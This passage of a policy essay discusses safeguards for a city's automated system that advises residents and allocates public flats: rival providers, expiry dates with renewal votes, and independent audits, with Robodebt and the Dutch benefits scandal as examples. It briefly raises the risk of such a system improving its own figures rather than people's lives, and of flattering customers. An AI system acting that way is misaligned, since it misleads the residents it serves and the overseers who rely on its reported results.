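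Rival providers would help reduce the uniformity that worried Mill and Koralus. If the resident could take her records to another adviser, a mistake in the city's model would affect fewer people, and she could compare the two sets of advice. Competition costs money because several organisations have to do similar work, and it gives companies a reason to flatter their customers. If all the advisers run on the same underlying model, the competition may not be real. Residents also can't choose between rival systems for allocating the same public flats, so competition is more useful for advice than for decisions about access.

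An expiry date would make the city's system end after, say, three years unless the council voted to renew it. This addresses the fear of a manager that nobody can remove. China's one-child policy had no expiry date and lasted 35 years, five longer than promised. The vote will be a formality if the city can no longer manage without the system, so the city also has to pay for staff who can still allocate flats, and let them do some of the work regularly. Frequent renewal votes make it harder for residents to plan, so payments already promised to parents should continue even if the scheme ends.

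Independent measurement answers the objection that a manager will improve its own figures instead of people's lives. The Royal Commission suggested a body that could monitor and audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and ease of use. It needs direct access to records, because the Ombudsman who investigated Robodebt relied partly on what officials told him. It should also track what happens to people who refused the city's advice, and check generous schemes as carefully as harsh ones. Such checks might have established early how many Dutch parents were victims.

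To find out whether the city's advice helps, the auditors would have to leave some residents without it for comparison, and those residents might miss something useful. After three years, the auditors could tell the council how many people had complained and whether those who refused the advice had received worse flats. They would need another ten years or so to learn whether the people the city had encouraged to become parents were glad they had.
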